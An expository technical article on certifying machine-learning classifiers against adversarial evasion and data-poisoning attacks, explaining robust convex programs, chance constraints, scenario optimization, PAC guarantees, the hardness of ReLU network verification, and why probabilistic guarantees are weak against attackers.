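# Certifying robustness from sampled scenarios: robust convex programs, chance constraints, scenario programs and PAC guarantees

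## The problem of infinitely many perturbations and the four-step route

A machine-learning model is robust if small changes to its data cannot make it fail. Certifying robustness means proving this mathematically instead of observing it in tests, which is difficult because there are infinitely many possible changes. One approach, from control engineering, is to draw a finite number of changes at random, check whether the model fails on any of them, and use a theorem to work out how far the result extends to the rest. This gives a statistical guarantee, which is weaker than a proof for every case but available for models too large or opaque for such a proof.

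### Evasion, poisoning and the certified radius

The models are mostly classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as an image stored as a list of numbers, computes a score for each possible class, and predicts the class with the highest score. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters step by step until the scores fit a set of labelled examples.

An attacker can alter the inputs to a finished model, which is called test-time evasion, or alter the training examples so that training produces a faulty model, which is called training-time poisoning. NIST, the US standards institute, lists both among the most widely studied attacks in its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025).

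Any guarantee needs a limit on what the attacker may do, usually a bound δ on the size of a change, measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance. The perturbation set is then the norm ball of radius δ around a given input, which contains all inputs within distance δ of it. *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2025) uses the same limit for both poisoning and evasion attacks. In a poisoning attack, the attacker picks an unknown fraction of the training inputs and moves each by at most δ, leaving the labels unchanged. In an evasion attack, the attacker does the same to the test inputs.

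The certified radius is the largest δ for which the guarantee is stated. For a single image, the guarantee is usually that the predicted class stays the same throughout the ball. Taheri and colleagues instead guarantee that accuracy on a whole test set drops by no more than a chosen amount α, whatever the attacker does within the radius. In either case, the certified radius differs from the radius at which attacks begin to succeed. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the true robust radius, as Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) explain in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*, while a formal proof gives a lower bound, and the gap between the two can be wide.

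### One image, one ball

Take a picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point x₀ with 3,072 coordinates. Let the attacker change every coordinate by up to 1/255 of the full brightness range, a change too slight for a person to notice. The ball is then a cube in 3,072 dimensions. Write f_i(x) for the score of class i and y for the correct class. The classifier is robust at x₀ if

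g(x) = max over i ≠ y of [f_i(x) − f_y(x)] < 0, for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ 1/255.

The function g measures how close the best wrong class comes to winning, and a negative value means that the correct class is ahead. The condition "for every x" is hard to check because the cube contains infinitely many points. Even if the image file can only store whole brightness steps, each coordinate has three options (down one, unchanged, up one), which still leaves about 10^1465 different images.

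A single point with g(x) ≥ 0, known as an adversarial example or counterexample, refutes the claim. Points with g(x) < 0 do not prove it, however many there are, unless one also knows how fast g can change between them. This is true even if the points come from a thorough search for counterexamples. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a point in the ball, repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most raises g, and moves back into the ball whenever a step leaves it.

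In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested how reliably a failed search indicates robustness by planting counterexamples in networks. They trained 26 small networks on random data to misclassify ten chosen points each and to resist attack everywhere else. Then they attacked each perturbation ball with PGD, using 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps per start, and with AutoAttack, a battery of several attack methods. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. In two networks where they measured the distance, the planted point lay on average less than a thousandth of a unit from the nearest correctly classified point, inside balls of radius 0.5 and 0.2, so the misclassified regions were extremely thin in at least one direction.

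These networks had at most 75 input values and were trained to hide errors, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary networks have such pockets. It does show that a counterexample can exist even when strong attacks fail to find one. Failed attacks have misled people in practice too. Zhou and colleagues recall a set of test problems in a 2023 verification competition for which no participant could find a counterexample. One team's software reported verifying all of them, but the claim later turned out to be unsound.

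Poisoning makes the problem worse. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an attacker who can alter all of them chooses about 154 million numbers. Seeing the effect of one choice requires retraining the model.

Software that verifies the whole ball exists, but exact verification is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all instances. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. The networks in their competition include one image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the vision transformers, a more recent design, have only two or three layers and under 80,000 parameters because their proposers shrank them to make verification feasible. Most of these tools also need to see inside the network, so a method that only needs to run the model and look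 at the output is appealing.

### Programs, constraints and random samples

In this literature, a "program" is an optimization problem in which we choose the values of decision variables to make an objective as small as possible while satisfying conditions called constraints. The program is convex if the objective is bowl-shaped or flat and the straight line between any two allowed choices contains only allowed choices. If a solver can't improve its answer to a convex program by taking a small step, that answer is the best possible.

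The theory applies to neural networks, which are far from convex, because it requires convexity only in the decision variables. Suppose the only decision variable is a number η, the margin, and the task is to find the smallest η with g(x) ≤ η for every x in the ball. For a fixed x, g(x) is just a number, so the constraint is linear in η however complicated the network is. If the smallest such η is negative, the classifier is robust at x₀. The program is hard because each of the infinitely many x in the ball adds a constraint. *The scenario approach for systems and control design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) summarizes the difficulty as "convex is easy, robust convex is difficult".

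Sampling needs a probability distribution, P, which assigns each part of the perturbation set the probability that a random draw lands there. The uniform distribution on the ball, for instance, gives equal volumes equal probability. *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) stresses that P is used both to generate the samples and to measure how much of the set violates the constraint. Depending on the problem, P may describe how often each case really occurs, or only how much weight the analyst gives it. With adversarial perturbations it is normally the latter, since an attacker does not draw perturbations from P.

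The draws must also be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same P and none depends on the others. Neither the successive points of a PGD attack nor the successive parameter values in one training run are i.i.d., because each step starts where the last one ended. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) notes that each sample should come from an independent run of the system, which takes substantial resources and in practice confines the method mainly to simulators. A network can at least be retrained as many times as the budget allows.

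Random sampling differs from an attack because its points are drawn i.i.d. from P. A run of clean draws therefore lets us bound the share of the set, as measured by P, that is bad, even though random draws are poor at finding rare bad points. An attack is far better at finding bad points, but a failed attack gives no measure of how many remain.

### The four steps

The first step turns the question about the model into a robust convex program (RCP), an optimization problem whose constraint must hold for every admissible perturbation. The second relaxes the RCP to a chance-constrained program (CCP), which allows the constraint to fail on a share of perturbations of at most ε, measured by P. Because this share is generally too hard to compute, the third step uses a scenario convex program (SCP), which imposes the constraint only on N i.i.d. draws from P, called scenarios. The fourth step provides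 a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee that, if N is large enough, the SCP's solution also satisfies the CCP's constraint with probability at least 1 − β over the draws.

### Where the route comes from

The chance constraint is the oldest part. Calafiore and Campi trace it to Charnes and Cooper's 1959 work on linear programs. Requiring a constraint to hold in every case has a long history in statistical decision theory. Calafiore and Campi suggest that this requirement came to be called "robust" in optimization through the influence of robust control, where an engineer knows a machine's physical parameters only within ranges and designs a controller to perform acceptably for all values in them.

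Both demands led to problems that were in general intractable. Calafiore and Campi proposed sampling the constraints and proving how many samples are enough. A year later, they brought the idea to control engineers in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (2006), where they argued that a large family of hard design problems becomes solvable in polynomial time if one accepts robustness in this "risk-adjusted sense". In 2008, Campi and Garatti's *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* sharpened the bound on the required number of samples so that it cannot be improved in general.

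In one example, Campi and colleagues used the method to choose two gains for cancelling noise in a system with four uncertain parameters. They drew 5,206 versions of the system at random and solved the convex program with one constraint for each version. With confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, the resulting design keeps the output variance at or below 1.16 for at least 99% of the possible systems.

The term "probably approximately correct" comes from the theory of machine learning that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. "Probably" refers to the confidence 1 − β and "approximately" to the tolerated share ε.

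Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2013), in *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach*, bounded how far the SCP's optimal value can lie from those of the RCP and the CCP, under extra assumptions about the problem. Earlier work had mostly dealt with how often the SCP's solution violates the constraint.

Work on neural networks came later. In 2021, Li and colleagues used scenario optimization to fit a simple linear approximation to a network inside a norm ball, then analysed the approximation instead of the network. In December 2025, Taheri and colleagues set out all four steps, from RCP to PAC guarantee, for both poisoning and evasion attacks. They treat training as a system that moves through the space of model parameters, and apply these steps to a barrier certificate, a function whose sign separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones.

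### Relaxation, not equivalence

The route replaces the robust problem with a finite one through a series of relaxations, so an answer to the finite problem does not necessarily solve the robust one. The route is therefore not a reduction in the usual computer science sense, which requires that an answer to the second problem also solve the first.

In an extreme example from Calafiore and Campi, u is a random number, uniform between 0 and 1, and the problem is to find the smallest fixed x, where x must be at least 1,000,000 if u is at most one millionth, and at least 0 otherwise. The robust answer is 1,000,000. If violations are allowed with any probability above one in a million, the answer falls to 0. The scenario program will usually return 0 too, because 5,206 draws of u, as many as in the control example, will all exceed one millionth about 99.5% of the time. A guarantee that this answer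 fails in at most 1% of cases would be true, but the answer would be 1,000,000 too small for anyone who needed every case covered.

If the SCP has no solution, neither does the RCP, because the SCP keeps only some of the RCP's constraints. For the image above, one sampled x with g(x) ≥ 0 is enough to rule out robustness, but a good result on the samples does not establish it. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues knew of no clear connection between the solution of the SCP and feasibility for the RCP, and gave an example to cast doubt on whether one could exist. Samari and colleagues note that in safety-critical systems, the guarantee cannot exclude violations that are rare but critical, and an attacker has every reason to look for those.

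## The robust convex program: what full verification asks for

An RCP has decision variables x and an uncertain quantity d, which the optimizer cannot choose. In the notation of Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, the program is

minimize cᵀx over x in X, subject to f(x, d) ≤ 0 for every d in D.

Here x is a list of n numbers, the decision variables, and no longer stands for an image. X is a bounded convex set of allowed choices, and D contains every admissible value of d. The objective cᵀx is a weighted sum of the entries of x, with fixed weights c. In the CIFAR-10 example, d is the change that the attacker adds to the clean image x₀.

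Assuming a linear objective loses no generality, because one can always add a variable t, minimize t, and require the original objective to be at most t for every d (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010, *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*).

The function f has to be convex in x for each fixed d. The choices of x that satisfy one constraint then form a convex set, and the choices that satisfy all of them form the intersection of these sets, which is convex even if there are infinitely many. This argument doesn't depend on how f varies with d. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues let D be any metric space, meaning any set with a distance between its points, and require little of f beyond staying bounded as d varies. So f can depend on d through a neural network of any shape, or through a whole training run.

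Li and colleagues fitted a linear approximation of a network inside a norm ball, which is an example of this with several decision variables. One way to write such a fit is to minimize η subject to |aᵀd + b − g(x₀ + d)| ≤ η for every d, where g is again the lead of the best wrong class over the correct one. The constraint is convex in the decision variables a, b and η, however irregular g is. It would generally not be convex if the approximation were itself a neural network and the optimizer had to choose its weights.

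The abbreviation "RCP" has a second meaning in this literature. Calafiore (2010), in *Random Convex Programs*, uses it for a random convex program, which has one constraint for each of N i.i.d. draws of the uncertain quantity and is the same as an SCP. Calafiore's statement that RCPs are typically efficient to solve is therefore about sampled programs. The same article lists robust convex programs among the hard problems.

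### A program with one variable

The margin program for the image classifier is an RCP whose only decision variable is η, because the network to be verified is already fixed:

minimize η, subject to g(x₀ + d) − η ≤ 0 for every d with ‖d‖∞ ≤ δ.

The optimum η* is the smallest upper bound on g over the ball, so it equals the worst-case value of g over all perturbations. A negative η* proves robustness with certainty. If η* is positive, the perturbation that attains it is an adversarial example. If η* is zero, some perturbation produces a tie.

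Suppose d is a single number between −1 and 1 and g(d) = −0.5 + 2·max(0, d − 0.8). Then g stays at −0.5 until d reaches 0.8 and rises to −0.1 at d = 1, so η* = −0.1 and the classifier is robust. If the weight 2 becomes 3, g reaches +0.1 at d = 1 and η* = 0.1. The classifier now fails, although g is still negative on more than 98% of the interval, because the optimum depends only on the worst point, however rare it is.

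Taheri and colleagues build the same kind of program for poisoning. Their certificate is a neural network that maps the attacked model's parameters θ to one number. They train it first and then hold it fixed, so the program stays convex. The certificate must meet three sign conditions for every θ and every poisoning within the radius. Each condition becomes a constraint that requires a quantity that should be negative, minus η, to be at most zero. An indicator factor, equal to 1 where the condition applies and 0 elsewhere, switches the constraint off outside that region. The same η appears in all three constraints, so η* is the worst margin among them. If η* is negative, the certificate is exact, and no poisoning within the radius can lower accuracy by more than α.

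Taheri and colleagues also restrict η to values of at most zero. If a certificate fails somewhere by a positive amount, the program has no solution rather than a positive optimum. Such a failure is less conclusive than for the image classifier, where a positive η* means that an adversarial example exists. The three conditions are sufficient but not necessary for safety, so the model may still be robust, and a different certificate might prove it.

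### Infinite sets of constraints that collapse

The margin program is linear in a single variable, but it is hardly easier to solve, because checking whether a proposed η is allowed means finding the largest value of g over the ball, which is the original problem. Bertsimas and colleagues call this inner maximization the subproblem. Whether a robust program is tractable depends mostly on whether its subproblem can be solved efficiently.

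Kanamori and Takeda, in *Worst-Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty*, explain the difficulty of the RCP by its possibly infinite number of constraints, while noting that some robust programs reduce to tractable ones. A linear classifier is the simplest example. With two classes, g(x₀ + d) = g(x₀) + wᵀd for some fixed list of weights w. The attacker does best by moving every coordinate by the full δ in the direction of the sign of its weight, which raises g by δ times the sum of the absolute weights. The infinitely many constraints therefore amount to one:

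η ≥ g(x₀) + δ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

If the absolute weights add up to 100 and δ is 1/255, the attacker can raise g by about 0.39. An image with g(x₀) = −0.5 is then certainly safe, with η* of about −0.11.

Bertsimas and colleagues survey many such reformulations. When the coefficients of a linear constraint range over a polyhedron (a region with flat faces), the reformulation uses duality. The subproblem is a linear program, so it has a dual, a minimization problem with the same optimal value. Replacing the maximum with this minimum changes the requirement from "for every d" to "for some values of the dual variables", and the optimizer can choose those values along with x. The table gives the main cases. Second-order cone programs and semidefinite programs are broader classes of convex problems than linear programs, and solvers also handle them efficiently.

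| Constraint | Admissible values of d | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Polyhedron, ℓ1 ball or ℓ∞ ball | Linear program |
| Linear | Ellipsoid | Second-order cone program |
| Convex quadratic | One ellipsoid | Semidefinite program |
| Convex quadratic | Polyhedron or intersection of ellipsoids | NP-hard |
| Semidefinite | Ellipsoid or polyhedron | NP-hard in general |

When a reformulation exists, requiring full robustness can take less computing time than working with probabilities. Bertsimas and colleagues chose portfolios from ten risky assets using 300 months of past returns. They solved 600 robust versions of the problem in a little under ten minutes in total, while eight versions that directly minimized the probability of a loss took about 5.2 hours.

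The table also shows that going from one ellipsoid to an intersection of several is enough to make a robust quadratic program NP-hard in general, so an efficient algorithm for all instances would imply P = NP. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues give another hard case from control engineering, parametric linear matrix inequalities, which require a matrix to stay positive or negative definite for all values of some parameters.

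### Why neural networks are hard

Most of the networks in this literature use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The function's kink at zero takes these networks out of the tractable classes. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), linear programming can check a network whose units all use the identity function, but the problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks. The standard proof, from the 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex, starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C".

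Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a compact version of the argument, with one hidden layer and four ReLU units for each clause. Each true/false variable becomes an input z between 0 and 1, and the clause "z₁ or z₂ or z₃" contributes

⅔[ReLU(z₁ − ½) + ReLU(z₂ − ½) + ReLU(z₃ − ½)] − ReLU((z₁ + z₂ + z₃)/3 − ⅓)

to the output. For a negated variable, 1 − z takes the place of z. If all three inputs are 0, the clause is false and contributes 0. If one, two or three of them are 1, the contribution is exactly ⅓, because the last term cancels the excess. Values in between don't help: with all three inputs at ½ the contribution is −1/6. Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the total output.

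With m clauses, the largest possible output is therefore m/3 if some assignment satisfies the whole formula, and at most (m − 1)/3 if none does. If we subtract a threshold between these two numbers from the output, we can tell from the sign of η* whether the formula has a solution, so an efficient exact verifier could solve 3-SAT efficiently. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark that uses this construction to catch bugs in verification software, by encoding 100 random 3-SAT formulas with known answers as ReLU networks.

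Such networks remain hard to verify even when their weights are not finely tuned. Soltanalian proved this for networks with independent Gaussian noise added to every weight and bias, with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. Unless randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem efficiently, no verifier that always gives the right answer has polynomial expected running time on all of these noisy networks. The proof uses formulas that are either fully satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. The gap between the two possible outputs then grows in proportion to m, and noise of this size is very unlikely to close it.

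The problem can be hard even when the input is one-dimensional. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that it is NP-complete for deep ReLU networks that are four units wide and have a single input between 0 and 1. The set of perturbations is then just a line segment, but many layers can fold it into a very large number of pieces. At a width of one unit, the problem is solvable in polynomial time.

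### How far exact verifiers get

These theorems concern worst-case networks, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. In practice, exact verifiers settle many instances. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes their usual method, branch and bound, which splits the problem into subproblems and bounds each one. The number of subproblems can grow exponentially.

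Ladner and colleagues report a test on six image classifiers trained to be certifiably robust. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, or 5%. The timeout rate ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across networks and was highest for a wide seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 2/255. This is a good result for perturbations of single images, though on networks trained for certification.

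Certificates that must hold over an entire state space are still much smaller. The competition's benchmark for these certificates covers control tasks with two to six state dimensions. In the certificate of Taheri and colleagues, the state is the full list of a model's parameters, and even a small image classifier has thousands of them.

A finished proof may also fail to account for rounding, because many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, whereas the deployed network computes with rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues note that a point very close to the boundary can change sides depending on how the network is executed, so a margin of −0.1 gives more assurance than one of −10⁻⁹.

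All of this assumes that the verifier has a description of the system. Taheri and colleagues say their RCP is also intractable because, under an unknown poisoning attack, the map from one set of model parameters to the next is unavailable. More computing power would not supply this map. Without it, the analyst can only run the system, and runs alone do not establish the worst case.

### Exact certification of poisoned training

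The unknowns depend on what the analyst takes as given. If the training code, starting parameters and order of the examples are all fixed, each training step is ordinary arithmetic, and only the attacker's choices are unknown. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) use this to solve the inner maximization directly in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*.

A single mixed-integer quadratically constrained program encodes the attack, the whole training run and the final test. Some of its variables must be whole numbers, and its constraints may contain products of two variables. The variables include the altered training data, along with yes-or-no variables that record whether the attacker changed each training example, which ReLU units are active, and which class the trained model predicts for each test example. The products arise because the weights depend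 on the poisoned data, so a layer multiplies one unknown by another. The weights are constants only when a verifier checks a finished network. The objective is the damage to the trained model, for example its number of test errors, and the maximum is the exact worst case.

The solver tracks the damage done by the most damaging attack found so far and an upper limit on the damage any attack could do. When the two are equal, the solver has proved that no attack does more damage than the one it found. If it runs out of time first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate, but a looser one.

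So far this works for very small problems. All the experiments use a single linear layer, on three datasets:

- **Iris:** 80 training examples with four features
- **Halfmoons:** 100 training examples with two features, expanded to nine
- **Diabetes:** 320 training examples with ten features

Each run had a limit of one hour. On Diabetes, the solver found an optimal attack that changes 50 labels by up to 0.5 each and makes the training loss oscillate instead of settling. On Halfmoons, where the attacker flips labels, the solver proved optimality only for fewer than six flips. The set of possible attacks is finite but already large at six flips, since there are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six labels out of 100.

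The alternative is a method that is sound but incomplete. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calls a method sound if it declares a property true only when it is true, and complete if it confirms every true property. Its own method computes a region that contains every set of parameters the training could reach under attack. The region may also contain parameters that no attack can produce, so the method can fail to certify a robust model. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2025) also computes sound bounds, using mixed-integer programs with products of variables.

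Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues found that existing incomplete methods guaranteed a test accuracy of 0% in every setting they tried. They attribute this to their datasets being smaller than those in earlier work, so the comparison puts the incomplete methods at a disadvantage. Their exact certificate also holds only for one random seed, meaning one choice of starting parameters and data order, whereas Taheri and colleagues draw the starting parameters at random.

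## The chance constraint: from every perturbation to all but a small share

The chance-constrained program gives up the worst case and lets the constraint fail on some perturbations, as long as they are improbable enough:

minimize cᵀx over x in X, subject to P[f(x, d) ≤ 0] ≥ 1 − ε.

P is the sampling distribution, and ε is a small number that the analyst chooses, such as 0.01. The violation probability of a choice x is

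V(x) = P[f(x, d) > 0],

the probability that a fresh draw of d breaks the constraint. The program therefore looks for the x with the lowest cost among those with V(x) ≤ ε. Many papers also call the limit ε the violation probability. The program itself is deterministic, as Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, point out, because V(x) is a fixed number for each x.

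In the margin program, V(η) is the probability that g exceeds η, so the optimum is the smallest η that g exceeds with probability at most ε. Statisticians call this number a quantile, and in finance it is the value at risk. For the failing one-dimensional classifier from the previous section, g stays at −0.5 until d reaches 0.8 and then rises to +0.1 at d = 1. If P is uniform between −1 and 1 and ε = 5%, g may exceed η for every d above 0.9. The optimum is then −0.2 and the classifier passes, although the RCP's optimum is +0.1. With ε = 1%, g may exceed η only for d above 0.98, so the optimum is +0.04 and the classifier fails. The failing perturbations make up about 1.7% of the interval, so the classifier passes if ε is above that share and fails if ε is below it.

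Setting ε to zero nearly restores the RCP, since violations can then occur only with probability zero. If f is continuous in d and P gives positive probability to every small region of the perturbation set, there are no violations, because a violation at one point would extend to all nearby points, which together have positive probability.

### The choice of sampling distribution

An RCP needs only the set of admissible perturbations, but a CCP also needs a probability distribution P over that set, and V(x) is undefined without it. In the example, the classifier fails for d above about 0.967. With the same classifier and perturbation set, the probability of failure is 1.7% if P is uniform on the whole interval, 17% if P is uniform between 0.8 and 1, 50% if P assigns equal probability to −1 and 1 and none to other values, and zero if P assigns no probability to values above 0.9.

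*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) interprets the probability as a long-run frequency, the share of perturbations that leave the model's output unchanged in an endless series of independent draws. It also describes this share as the proportion of harmless perturbations among all possible ones, which only makes sense relative to P, because proportions of an infinite set are undefined without a distribution.

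The choice matters for real networks too. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a ResNet18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the prediction stayed correct, counting only images that the network initially classified correctly. They fitted the learned distribution to fool the network as often as possible.

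| Perturbations within the ℓ∞ ball | Radius 4/255 | Radius 8/255 | Radius 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 99.71 | 99.30 | 97.26 |
| Learned distribution | 96.77 | 90.98 | 76.27 |
| PGD attack, ten steps | 34.91 | 6.33 | 0.05 |

At a radius of 8/255, this network would meet a chance constraint with ε = 1% on average under uniform noise, but violate it by a wide margin under the learned distribution.

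Geng and Xie assume that P exists and stays fixed, but not that anyone knows it. Anderson and Sojoudi, in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, likewise require only the ability to sample from P. This is convenient if the perturbations are noise from a camera sensor, because recordings of that noise are already samples from P. Adversarial perturbations have no such natural source, so the analyst writes a program to generate them, and P is the distribution that program produces.

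### Why the relaxed program is still hard

Relaxing the constraint usually destroys convexity, as Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues note. Suppose there are two decision variables, and d takes one of three values. With probability 5% the constraint is x₁ ≥ 1, with probability 5% it is x₂ ≥ 1, and otherwise there is no constraint. If ε is 5%, the point (1, 0) is allowed because it fails only in the second case, and (0, 1) because it fails only in the first. The point halfway between them, (½, ½), fails in both cases, with a total probability of 10%, so it is not allowed. The allowed set is therefore not convex, even though each constraint is linear.

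The solver has to choose which cases may violate the constraint, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of cases. Geng and Xie report that chance-constrained optimization is strongly NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee an objective value within a constant factor of the optimum.

The other difficulty is computing V(x) for a single candidate. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) writes the probability that a perturbation fools a classifier as an integral, following a 2018 paper by Webb and colleagues. In the notation used here, it is

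∫ 1[g(x) ≥ 0] p(x) dx,

where p is the density of the perturbed inputs and the bracket equals 1 where the classifier fails and 0 elsewhere. For a CIFAR-10 image, the integral runs over 3,072 variables, and nobody has a formula for the boundary at which the bracket jumps. A grid with only two points per variable would already have about 10^925 points.

The margin program has only the second difficulty. Raising η never increases V(η), so the allowed values of η form a half-line, which is convex for any network and any P. For a fixed η, random draws also give a usable estimate of V(η). Each draw either fails or doesn't, so the estimate's error depends on the number of draws and the true failure frequency, not on the number of pixels. Geng and Xie warn that such simulation can become intractable in high dimensions, but the number of draws needed doesn't grow with dimension, though it is large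 when failures are rare.

In a few cases, the whole program is easy to solve. The best known is a program with a single linear constraint and Gaussian noise, which becomes a second-order cone program if ε is at most one half. Suppose the earlier linear classifier, whose absolute weights add up to 100, has 3,072 weights of equal magnitude, and every input coordinate receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/255. About a third of the coordinates then move further than the attacker is allowed to move them, but the individual changes mostly cancel out, so g has a standard deviation of only about 0.007. For an image with g(x₀) = −0.1, the CCP's optimum at ε = 1% is about −0.08, so the image passes comfortably. In contrast, an attacker who moves every coordinate by 1/255 in the harmful direction raises g to about +0.29.

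### Joint and separate constraints

Certificates often have several conditions, which can share one chance constraint or have one each. A joint constraint requires all conditions to hold at once with probability at least 1 − ε. Separate constraints require each condition i to hold with probability at least 1 − εᵢ.

Separate constraints can allow a much higher overall probability of failure than a joint constraint with the same limit. Suppose a ten-class classifier has a separate constraint for each of the nine wrong classes, and each constraint allows its class to overtake the correct one with probability 1%. If each failure occurs with that probability and no two coincide, the classifier is wrong with probability 9%. In general, by the union bound, the probability that at least one constraint fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities. Separate constraints therefore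 imply a joint one if their limits add up to at most ε. For example, three limits of a third of a percent imply a joint limit of 1%. Geng and Xie note that finding a good way to divide ε is usually difficult.

A joint constraint can also be written as a single constraint on the maximum of the functions. The function g already has this form, since it is the maximum over all wrong classes. Taking the maximum keeps the constraint convex in the decision variables, though it may destroy other structure that a solver could use.

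### Probability over perturbations, or over states as well

For certificates on dynamical systems, the guarantee also depends on what is random. In the poisoning certificate of Taheri and colleagues, the state θ is the list of the model's parameters, and Δ is the attacker's change to the training data. One guarantee is that, for every θ, the conditions hold for all but a share ε of the poisonings. A weaker one is that they hold for all but a share ε of the pairs (θ, Δ). With ε = 1%, the weaker guarantee would allow the conditions to fail at 1% of the states under every poisoning, provided that they never fail at the rest.

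Taheri and colleagues use both forms. Their CCP, as printed, requires each of the three barrier conditions to hold with probability at least 1 − ε for every θ. Their proof bounds the probability, over θ and Δ together, that at least one of the three fails. The sample-size theorem applies to the second form, so that is the one they certify.

The two versions differ most for the conditions on starting states and unsafe states, which do not involve the poisoning. For a fixed θ, each of these conditions either holds or fails, so its probability is 1 or 0. Read literally, the printed program would therefore require them for every state, as the RCP does, while the version in the proof allows exceptions.

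By Markov's inequality, the weaker guarantee implies a limited form of the stronger one. If random pairs fail with probability ε, then at most a share ε/α₂ of the states fail with probability above α₂. With ε = 1%, at most 10% of the states can have a failure probability above 10%. To guarantee that 99% of the states each fail with probability at most 1%, the failure probability for pairs must be at most 0.01%, a hundred times stricter than the 1% in the first example.

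Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, use this inequality to build guarantees with two levels, a share of states and, for each of those states, a probability over disturbances. In one procedure they draw one disturbance per state, and in another they draw many, which gives direct evidence about each state but requires a simulator or another way to return the system to the same state. They measure the share of states by volume, using a uniform distribution over the safe set, so a real system may spend much of its time in the small part of the set that the guarantee leaves out.

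### The adversary objection

The main objection to using a chance constraint for security is that attackers do not draw their perturbations from P. Its premises are:

1. The certificate establishes V ≤ ε, which limits the total probability of the failing perturbations under P. It does not establish that there are none.
2. An attacker chooses a perturbation by searching for one that works.
3. An attacker who finds one failing perturbation can use it every time.

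For any ε above zero, an attack may therefore succeed every time even though V is below ε. Under the Gaussian noise, the linear classifier misclassifies the image with g(x₀) = −0.1 with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵. The image would pass even if ε were one in a trillion, but an attacker who knows only the signs of the weights can change the prediction.

The premise about what the certificate establishes is true by definition, and the premise about search describes evasion and poisoning attacks. Whether the attacker can find a failing perturbation is an empirical question. Zhou and colleagues planted counterexamples in small networks that strong attacks mostly missed, so a rare failure can also be hard for an attacker to find. But on the more ordinary ResNet18 that Wang and colleagues tested, AutoAttack succeeds on every image at a radius of 16/255, even though uniform noise changes the prediction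 in fewer than 3% of cases.

Geometry helps to explain the gap. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If an attacker may change each pixel within some range, the admissible images form a cube in 784 dimensions. Suppose the classifier fails everywhere in a smaller cube inside it that spans a fraction s of each pixel's range. The smaller cube fills s^784 of the larger cube's volume, which is 1% when s is 0.01^(1/784), or about 0.994.

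So a failing cube can span 99.4% of every pixel's range and still satisfy a chance constraint with ε = 1% under uniform sampling. A random draw usually misses this cube because, on average, between four and five of its 784 pixels fall into the excluded 0.6% of their range. An attacker could move such a draw into the cube by changing those few pixels by tiny amounts. Tightening ε to one in a million makes little difference, since the failing cube can still span 98.3% of every range. A failing cube that spans half of every range has a volume of about 10⁻²³⁶, so no feasible number of uniform draws would hit it.

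The example is unrealistic in that testing the clean image alone would expose the failure, since the clean image lies at the centre of the large cube and a smaller cube this wide must contain the centre. But it is easy to construct a failing region that avoids the centre. Suppose the classifier fails whenever one particular pixel is in the top 1% of its range, whatever the other 783 pixels are. This slab also fills 1% of the volume, but the clean image is well outside it, and the attacker has to change only one pixel.

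### When random noise is the threat

Many systems face random noise rather than attackers. Anderson and Sojoudi give measurement errors in control and finance as examples, and cite the standards body ISO's view that absolute safety doesn't exist and the aim should be tolerable risk. Random noise can still do real harm. They cite earlier work in which small uniform noise caused MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks to misclassify well over 10% of inputs. But a worst-case analysis may reject a system for a failure that random noise will practically never cause.

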